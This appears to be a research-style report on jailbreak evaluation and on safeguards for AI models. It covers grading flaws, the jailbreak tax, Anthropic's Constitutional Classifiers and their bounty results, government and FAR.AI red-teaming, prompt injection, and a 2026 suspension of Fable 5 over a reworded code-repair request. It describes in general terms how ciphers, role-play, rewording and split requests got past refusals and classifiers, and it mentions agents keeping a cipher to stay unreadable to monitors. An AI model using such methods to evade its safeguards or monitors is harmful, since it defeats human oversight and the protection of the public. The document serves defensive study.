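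One group of researchers claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Many graders at the time checked only whether the model had refused, some by searching for stock refusal phrases, so they could count such answers as successes.

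Souly and colleagues built a grader that gives credit for useful content instead:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't. Another language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, on scales converted to 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that complies but has no content.

Five paid raters scored 1,361 answers obtained with 17 jailbreaks, as a check on the new grader. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while the new grader was off by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks backwards. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for the new grader.

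Souly and colleagues ran 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o and two other models. Most scored poorly, and lenient grading had exaggerated how many worked well. But the models were still unsafe, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak that works well. When the researchers picked the best jailbreak for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three models.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 requests per model for each attack. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when answers were searched for refusal phrases, but in 4 when a language model scored them by Souly's rules. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed just translated the request back into English.

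No single grader was always the strictest. A third grader that Nguyen and colleagues used found no successes for a storytelling attack, while the Souly-style grader gave the same attack a 37% success rate. Without human ratings of the answers, they couldn't determine which was right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six graders with human ratings. The best two both split the judgment into smaller questions instead of asking for one overall verdict.

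The number of tries also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests without any jailbreak. It answered none of them on a single try. With 100 tries per request, the Souly-style grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of these may be real, as the work on shallow training would predict, but more tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly marks 0.7% of harmless answers as harmful and its errors are independent, it will mark at least one of 100 harmless answers as harmful about half the time.

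### Whether a jailbroken answer is still useful

A model may comply with a request in detail and still give a wrong answer. Souly and colleagues noticed that the jailbreaks best at preventing refusals also tended to make models less capable. To measure the loss of capability separately from refusals, they tested the jailbreaks on a model without refusal training and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that had prevented the most refusals tended to produce the worst answers.

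Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss a name and a measure:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) / accuracy without jailbreak

They measured the second accuracy only on questions where the jailbreak had overcome the refusal, so that remaining refusals would not count as lost accuracy. They tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using questions in mathematics and biology. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the tax as ranging from near zero for some attacks to over 90% for those in which another language model rewords the request.

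This is surprising because Souly and colleagues had found a rewording attack to be among the most effective. The two results are compatible, though, because Souly's grader checks whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known correct answers. Rewording may also remove details that a mathematics problem needs but a general request for instructions doesn't.

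If every jailbreak made a model much less capable, refusal training would still hinder attackers who got past it. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether jailbreaks have this effect on stronger models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from professional testers and from people who had reported flaws to Anthropic for a reward. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

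The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The accuracies behind those averages are:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (hazard-related biology) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
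| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

About two thirds of Opus's loss came from CloningScenarios. Its scores on the other four benchmarks fell by only about three percentage points on average. The jailbroken Opus also beat the plain Haiku on every benchmark, so an attacker would do better with a strong model and a jailbreak that lowers its scores than with a weak model that needs no jailbreak.

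The main reason seems to be that Opus 4.5 could decode more of the requests. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 hide the request in a cipher, and Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku couldn't. The tax also tended to rise with the amount of text a jailbreak added and with how much reasoning the questions required. Zhu and colleagues call the second pattern only suggestive because they had just five benchmarks.

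An attacker can choose which jailbreak to use, so the average over 28 jailbreaks doesn't describe what an attacker faces. One automated attack that gets past Anthropic's production classifiers reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%. However, most of the 28 don't defeat those classifiers, so their small effect on accuracy would matter mainly where classifiers are absent.

The test format probably makes the tax look smaller than it is. On a four-option test like GPQA Diamond, a model that understands nothing would still get about 25% by guessing. Haiku's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 39%, but the part of its score above 25% fell by about 64%. Several of the ten ways of asking also gave the answer options in plain text after the encoded question, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon has no list of options to offer. These problems matter much less for Opus, whose jailbroken scores are mostly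 far above the level of guessing.

Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The model worked as an agent, searching the web and delegating parts of the task to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40.0% on average, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On the single-question benchmarks, the same model's average losses were 8% to 15%.

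An agent jailbroken with a cipher has to keep using it for the whole task, because a monitor could read any step written in plain text. Zhu and colleagues instructed the agent to do this, but it used the cipher in only about 28% to 77% of its steps, depending on the cipher. The loss might have been larger if the agent had complied fully, and it might be much smaller for a skilled attacker who found a jailbreak better suited to agents. The 40% loss is weak evidence in either direction, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on a jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

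### Known attacks on open models in 2026

The jailbreak benchmark that Maple and colleagues published in October 2026 covers more kinds of harm. Attacks raised the overall rate of unsafe answers, but their effect varied widely by topic. Plain requests about violent crime got unsafe answers 1.56% of the time, and attacks raised this to 16.67%. For indiscriminate weapons, the rate rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. Sexual content had the highest rate for plain requests, at 20.31%, and its rate fell slightly with attacks, to 17.67%. Under attack, all eleven categories had rates between about 15% and 23%, so the disguises removed most of the difference in how reliably the models refused each topic.

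Role-play and ready-made templates worked best, drawing unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, followed by attacks that ask for the answer inside a fixed structure, at 32.8%. Encodings and other changes to the surface of the text drew unsafe answers only about 12% to 15% of the time. Maple and colleagues warn that encodings may have scored low because the models couldn't read the requests. If so, the figure could rise as models improve, unless their safety training covers encoded requests too.

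Grading was a serious weakness here too. In a comparison with human ratings, the automated grader passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. The second figure can't hold for the whole benchmark, because a grader with that error rate would flag 37.9% of answers even from a perfectly safe model, and the benchmark reported only 18.65% unsafe answers under attack. The grader must have made this mistake less often on the benchmark than on the rated sample, but nobody knows by how much. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the rates as precise. The differences between types of attack are large enough to be worth attention, but a gap of a few percentage points between two topics could easily be grading error.

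### From the laboratory to a service

Most of these experiments test a model without the safeguards a company would put around it. The o1 models were a partial exception, since OpenAI had placed a filter in front of them that blocked 78% of the direct requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. A complete service is therefore harder to get through than its model alone, but by less than the filter's performance on direct requests would suggest. The experiments also impose no penalty for failed attempts, which can lead to a ban on a monitored account.

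The requests are milder than what developers fear most. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that others could check the answers and publication would do no damage. Answering such a request shows that a model will comply, but gives the user little uplift. Zhu and colleagues used harmless questions for similar reasons and had to assume that the results carry over to dangerous ones. Maple and colleagues selected requests that most models handled safely but at least two of twelve did not. This is sensible for measuring the effect of an attack, but the starting rate of unsafe answers may not match the rate for requests that users actually make.

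Real attackers could succeed more or less often than the attacks tested in laboratories. Many people who want something harmful have never heard of these techniques and may give up after one refusal. A skilled attacker can study each failure, combine methods and spread a project over many conversations. The success rate of a fixed list of attacks therefore can't be used to estimate how long a determined team would need to get past a particular service's safeguards. To measure that, a developer has to let skilled people attack the whole system and record how long they take.

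## Tests of deployed systems by outside attackers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company has paid outsiders to attack them and has published estimates of the hours the attackers spent. The UK government and the nonprofit FAR.AI have run their own attacks on several companies' products.

### How the classifiers are built

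A classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) had language models write most of the examples. They began with a "constitution", a written list of topics to block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and topics to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry. A model without refusal training then wrote requests on all the topics, with harmful and harmless answers to each request.

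Next they made many versions of each example by translating it, paraphrasing it or rewriting it in the form of a known jailbreak. This was meant to reduce mismatched generalization, since a classifier trained on many forms of the same content is less likely to miss a new form. They also used a language model to generate new attacks, and added a large amount of ordinary harmless text. A developer worried about a new kind of weapon can edit the constitution and generate a new training set.

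The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt. Its training examples included prompts in which a user tries to agree on a code with the model, because such a code can defeat any filter that checks only the answer, as Glukhov and colleagues had pointed out. The other checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token, it estimated the probability that the whole answer would be harmful, and if the estimate crossed a threshold, the service cut the answer off.

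A service that shows answers as the model writes them can't take back what the user has already read. It also can't undo a decision to stop. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the second classifier partly on its highest estimate so far:

score after t tokens = max(p₁, p₂, …, p_t)

Here p₁ is the estimate after the first token, p₂ the estimate after the second, and so on. A single high estimate in a harmless answer counts as a full mistake, even if later estimates are low, because in real use it would have ended the answer. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, so the researchers started with the separate estimates and gradually shifted to the maximum.

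### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested this by recruiting attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for people who find security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. Attackers could earn up to $15,000 by finding one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards.

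The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and only nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five.

Even the best reports succeeded in large part because of how the grader awarded points. Some attackers asked a vaguer, more innocent question and got an answer that overlapped with the harmful one. Others drew out very long answers that earned points because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these high-scoring answers would have helped a real attacker much less than their scores suggest.

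They also replayed a random sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore accounted for most of the reduction against these attackers, who were presumably trying to write prompts that the model itself wouldn't refuse.

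The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so the thousands of hours attackers spent without finding a universal jailbreak are evidence about a system too restrictive to sell. Its classifiers were also as large as the model they guarded, which satisfies the principle of safety-capability parity but is expensive.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The fault was in the software around the classifier, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault.

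Sharma and colleagues tried to relate the results to real projects with a simple model. The most successful attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a project. For a project that needs detailed answers at all ten steps, the chance of getting them is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration. The assumption that all steps are equally hard is doubtful, because more than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question and only four contained one to the hardest. The safeguards would be much less effective against a project whose difficult steps resemble the easy questions.

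### The public challenge

Sharma and colleagues then built a smaller version that was meant to be practical to use and covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with computer-generated attacks instead of human attackers. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the attacks' success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of 19 conversations that could be due to chance.

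In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration model with classifiers of this type. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered another's method borderline universal, because it needed parts of the answer as input for the last question. The most successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing harmful words with harmless ones, all known types of attack.

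The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, but someone who wants a chemical weapon can check a recipe only by trying it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them. But the largest prize the company advertised was $20,000, and a well-funded group might put in far more effort than these volunteers.

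### The 2026 successor

Further attacks exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to repair in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through an innocent-looking document and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer using metaphors or substitute words, so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Both types of attack reduced the model's accuracy, but the size of the reduction varied considerably between attacks.

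The remedy was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It costs about 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To cut this cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, which checks all traffic and passes on only the suspicious part, about a tenth. The smaller classifier can be over-cautious because its flags lead to a second check, not a refusal.

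In the final version, the first check is a probe, which uses numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here, a is the list of the model's internal numbers at the current token, w is the list of learned weights, one for each number, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for a mid-sized Google model, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. They trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

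The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. This pair did better than two text classifiers, apparently because the probe and the larger classifier make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

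Attackers in bounty programmes tested all four designs, again with eight questions. The table counts "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Running cost relative to the 2025 design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer (2025 design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
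| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one vulnerability, which took them 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions.

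These counts are too small to rank the newer designs. At the third design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed between one and two vulnerabilities, so finding one is weak evidence that the probe made the system safer. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old design's rate. That is better evidence of progress, although the questions and rewards changed between some of the tests.

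The bounty attackers found no universal jailbreak in the third design either. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists, in the final design as well as the third.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Much of that drop can't be due to the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The lower cost is a clearer gain. The final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, so expense is no longer much of a reason for a developer to go without classifiers.

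### False alarms when attackers are rare

A refusal rate of 0.05% or 0.1% sounds negligible, but almost everyone who uses a language model is harmless. Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests and that 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones will stop 95 attacks and block about 10,000 innocent requests. The share of blocked requests that are malicious is

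95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

If 100 of 10 million requests were malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of innocent requests would stop 95 attacks and block about 10,000 innocent requests. Catching 99% of attacks would stop four more, while halving the false-positive rate would spare about 5,000 innocent requests. If 10,000 of the requests were malicious, the original classifier would stop 9,500 attacks and block about 9,990 innocent requests, so nearly half of its blocks would be correct. The share of blocks that are correct therefore depends heavily on how common attacks are, which outsiders seldom know. On the same traffic, the 2025 prototype would have refused about 4.4 million requests.

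In the first example, a company that banned every user after one flag would ban about 100 innocent people for each attacker. It would do better to look for accounts with repeated flags. But false alarms aren't independent, because a toxicologist asks about toxins every day. If they were, two requests from a harmless user would both set off the classifier only once in a million times. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

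A few people can therefore be blocked far more often than average. Suppose that 1% of the 10 million requests are about chemistry or biology and that these draw half of the false alarms. Then 5,000 of these 100,000 requests are wrongly blocked, a rate of 5%, compared with 0.1% for the service overall. A developer that lowers the blocking threshold, as Anthropic did when it enlarged the safety margin on Fable 5, accepts more false alarms to catch more attacks.

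A test that counts only jailbreaks will miss how often a model refuses harmless requests. Scale AI's *Fortress* benchmark pairs each of its 1,010 expert-written harmful prompts with a harmless one, and scores every model separately on harmful answers and needless refusals.

### The UK government's attackers

Companies decide which results of their own tests to publish, so independent attacks are a useful check. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has a team that tries to break the safeguards of leading models and reports the weaknesses it finds to the developers.

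Getting past the safeguards of deployed models has become harder. *Safeguards in 2025+* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of that team, described 2024 as a year in which attackers had the advantage, when models refused plain requests for something dangerous but answered reworded ones. Davies expected much stronger defences, and more sophisticated attackers, from 2025 onwards. By 2026 his team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The same report describes how four of the institute's experts got instructions for making anthrax from an unnamed chatbot, which refused their direct requests and gave the instructions only after a custom program had sent it thousands of automated prompts.

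In the bounties on Anthropic's classifiers, attackers found four universal jailbreaks against the 2025 design, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Cunningham and colleagues report that the only one found against the second design took 100 hours. These few successes came from different people under different rules, so they can't be combined into a single trend. But they agree with Davies' account that a skilled attacker now needs hours or days to break a good safeguard, when a minute's rewording used to be enough.

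However, the institute has still found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Gemini, according to The Indian Express. An earlier set of tests covered 22 unnamed models. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* puts the total at 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly one for every 29 attempts, with every model vulnerable. In 2026 the institute's researchers also published an automated attack that gets past classifiers guarding commercial models.

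Six hours of work is a large obstacle for someone who tries a few prompts out of anger or curiosity, but a small one for a criminal group, which has to do the work only once. After that, its members can use the jailbreak as often as they like, or sell it, until the developer notices. Davies concluded that preventing jailbreaks forever would probably be too hard, and that developers should also aim to make access hard to keep, by detecting new jailbreaks quickly and training the model against them. An attacker who spent hours finding a jailbreak would then have access for days instead of months. Anthropic's published bounty results show how long it took to find a jailbreak, but not how long it would have kept working.

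### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI compared rival companies by attacking their models in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from June and July 2026 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques put the harmful request inside a story or an unfinished document, while others claim false authority, encode the text or send a follow-up message. There are more than 100 million valid combinations of these techniques, and the team tried 1,500 on each model. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced attacker assembled the other 500 by hand.

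The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests openly stated a harmful purpose. The other half were technical questions with little legitimate use. Two outside specialists had rated most of these questions as plausible and clearly harmful.

Timm and colleagues tested attacks in stages, separately in each domain, because running every attack on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each attack on eight requests and kept it if it succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half. They then tried the attacks that were left on all 72 requests and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

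| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

Of the expert's 500 attacks on the weaker models, 77% were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the attacks share their most effective parts, so the totals don't mean that Grok has 448 separate weaknesses. The expert's attacks were most successful in the same domains as the random attacks. Timm and colleagues infer that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not uncover new ones.

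The cost estimate imagines an attacker who tries the random attacks one by one, spends a few requests on each, and pays for a full test only when an attack looks promising:

cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried × attempts per attack

The estimate also corrects for attacks that are near-copies of one another. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for judging what an attack would cost.

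The $14,200 is a lower limit based on a standard statistical argument. If 3 in 1,000 random attacks worked on a model, the chance of 1,000 attacks all failing would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. So after 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 work. Timm and colleagues calculated the cost of finding an attack that rare. Twice as many failures would have roughly doubled the limit without any change in the model. The true cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could be far higher, and a successful attack of this kind might not exist.

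#### Grading errors and the biology result

In biology, the random attacks produced no universal jailbreak on any of the four models. Better safeguards are a plausible explanation, because bioweapons are among the dangers developers have worked hardest to prevent. Ten of the expert's attacks were universal biology jailbreaks on Grok's previous version, but none were on Grok 4.5.

But the automatic graders may also have contributed. People who checked 600 responses found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. The graders missed a third of the successes in biology, compared with 11% in cyberattacks. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked every time would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. They can't have been spread quite that evenly, because ten attacks passed on the older Grok. Still, a zero in biology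 is weaker evidence of safety than a zero in cyberattacks.

Grading errors are much less likely to explain the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI. The human check included 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review none was a successful jailbreak.

#### What the ranking leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which repeatedly change a prompt in response to what the model does. These can work better against strong defences, but running them on so many requests would have cost far too much. Determined attackers do adapt, as the British team did, so that team's six-hour success against an OpenAI chatbot is consistent with the zeros for OpenAI in this ranking. The tests also used only chat, without letting the model act on a computer, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct or would have helped an attacker.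 The ranking does not penalise refusals of harmless requests.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards requires a developer to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of these attacks reliably gets usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues stress that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure. Failing is more informative than passing, because it means a competitor already sells a model with defences against the same attacks. The researchers recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, putting independent filters on requests and answers, and testing combinations of attacks instead of one attack at a time.

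A company at the top of the ranking would have to spend any additional money on defending against rare and adaptive attacks, with uncertain returns. A company at the bottom could copy methods that others have published. It might still need time as well as money, since Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

The gap also limits how much the stronger companies' safeguards protect everyone else, since attackers can switch models. In July 2026, someone whom Fable 5 refused could turn to Grok 4.5, for which a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find. The refusal would still matter for projects that only the most capable models can help with.

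### Attacks through other people's content

In late 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks for AI agents. Several of them measure risks other than misuse by the user, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the user's AI agent will read. iAfrica reported that these attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result in the tracker, and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight Nvidia model.

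Google ranked first on prompt injection, but its Gemini 3.1 Pro had been the second weakest of the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, which is a reason not to treat safety as a single quantity. Gemini 4 Argon is newer and may also resist jailbreaks better, but a prompt-injection score can't establish that. The tracker's one finding about misuse by users was that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, so a model that refuses the first attempt may still comply if the user persists.

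## The Fable 5 suspension: one jailbreak and a government order

In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5, one of the most capable AI models, off the market because of a single jailbreak. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. It switched the model off worldwide on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July with an extra filter. Neither side disputed that the safeguards had let something through, but they disagreed about how much that mattered.

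### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted partners for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had repeatedly said models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Fable's safeguards therefore had to block public access to abilities the model still had. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

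Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found something narrower within two days of the release. It is unclear why they were looking. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Amazon declined to discuss it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon took its findings to the administration. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

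Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

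### A security review recast as a repair

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who runs Luta Security, and she described the method publicly. In the account Willison (2026) quotes, the researchers took open-source code with known flaws and added new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused their request for a security review but repaired the same code when they asked it to. With further manual work, they turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

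This was a reformulated request. Repairing a flaw requires finding it, so the second request called for much of the same work as the first, but it no longer resembled a security test. A repair also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. Testing the repair often requires triggering the flaw in the old code, which is close to attacking it.

Blocking requests to fix code would annoy more customers than blocking the past-tense questions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion used. Few people need to ask a chatbot how criminals used to do things, but programmers ask for repairs all day. In *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), Moussouris says that this use "is not a guardrail bypass" and that it is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. She thought the supposed vulnerability "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic gave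 her a copy of the report, though Willison records that she told The Atlantic the company wasn't paying her.

### The safety margin

If the work was harmless, it is odd that Fable refused the first request. Anthropic's explanation is that the request fell within the safety margin, where its classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

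| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into systems to test them, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
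| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws, installing patches | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

On this list, reviewing code with well-known flaws is low-risk dual use, and repairing the same code is benign. The researchers had moved their request from one of these categories to the other, and Anthropic considers both fairly safe. The company calls this a minor jailbreak. It reserves "narrow harmful" for a bypass that unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour.

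A wide safety margin blocks many more harmless requests, which someone can then find a way to unblock. From outside, these refusals look the same as refusals that prevent something terrible, so an official who sees a model refuse a request and then comply with a reworded version has good reason to think the first refusal mattered.

Anthropic's classification also slightly favors the company. Anthropic says the technique involved only routine defensive work, but it lists writing exploits as high-risk and says it blocks their automatic generation. The one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report, however simple, belongs in that high-risk category, though the rest of the finding was in the margin.

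### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic mainly argued that Fable gave attackers no uplift, because they could get the same help from other models. It tested other models on the flaws from the report and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones. It also reported that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

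Anthropic is the only source for these test results and for the statement, at the end of June, that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on the model later produced none either. Only Anthropic has reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

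Even if one accepts the comparison, it covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. They used code with known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, which is a sensible way to check whether a model will comply because the testers know what it should find. But other models can often find known flaws too, so this method is unlikely to show whether the same wording would also bring out abilities that only Mythos has. Testing for those abilities would require trying the technique on code with flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the public accounts of the report don't describe a test that would have been likely to expose them.

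### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's cyber capabilities. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and would lift it once the company fixed the jailbreak.

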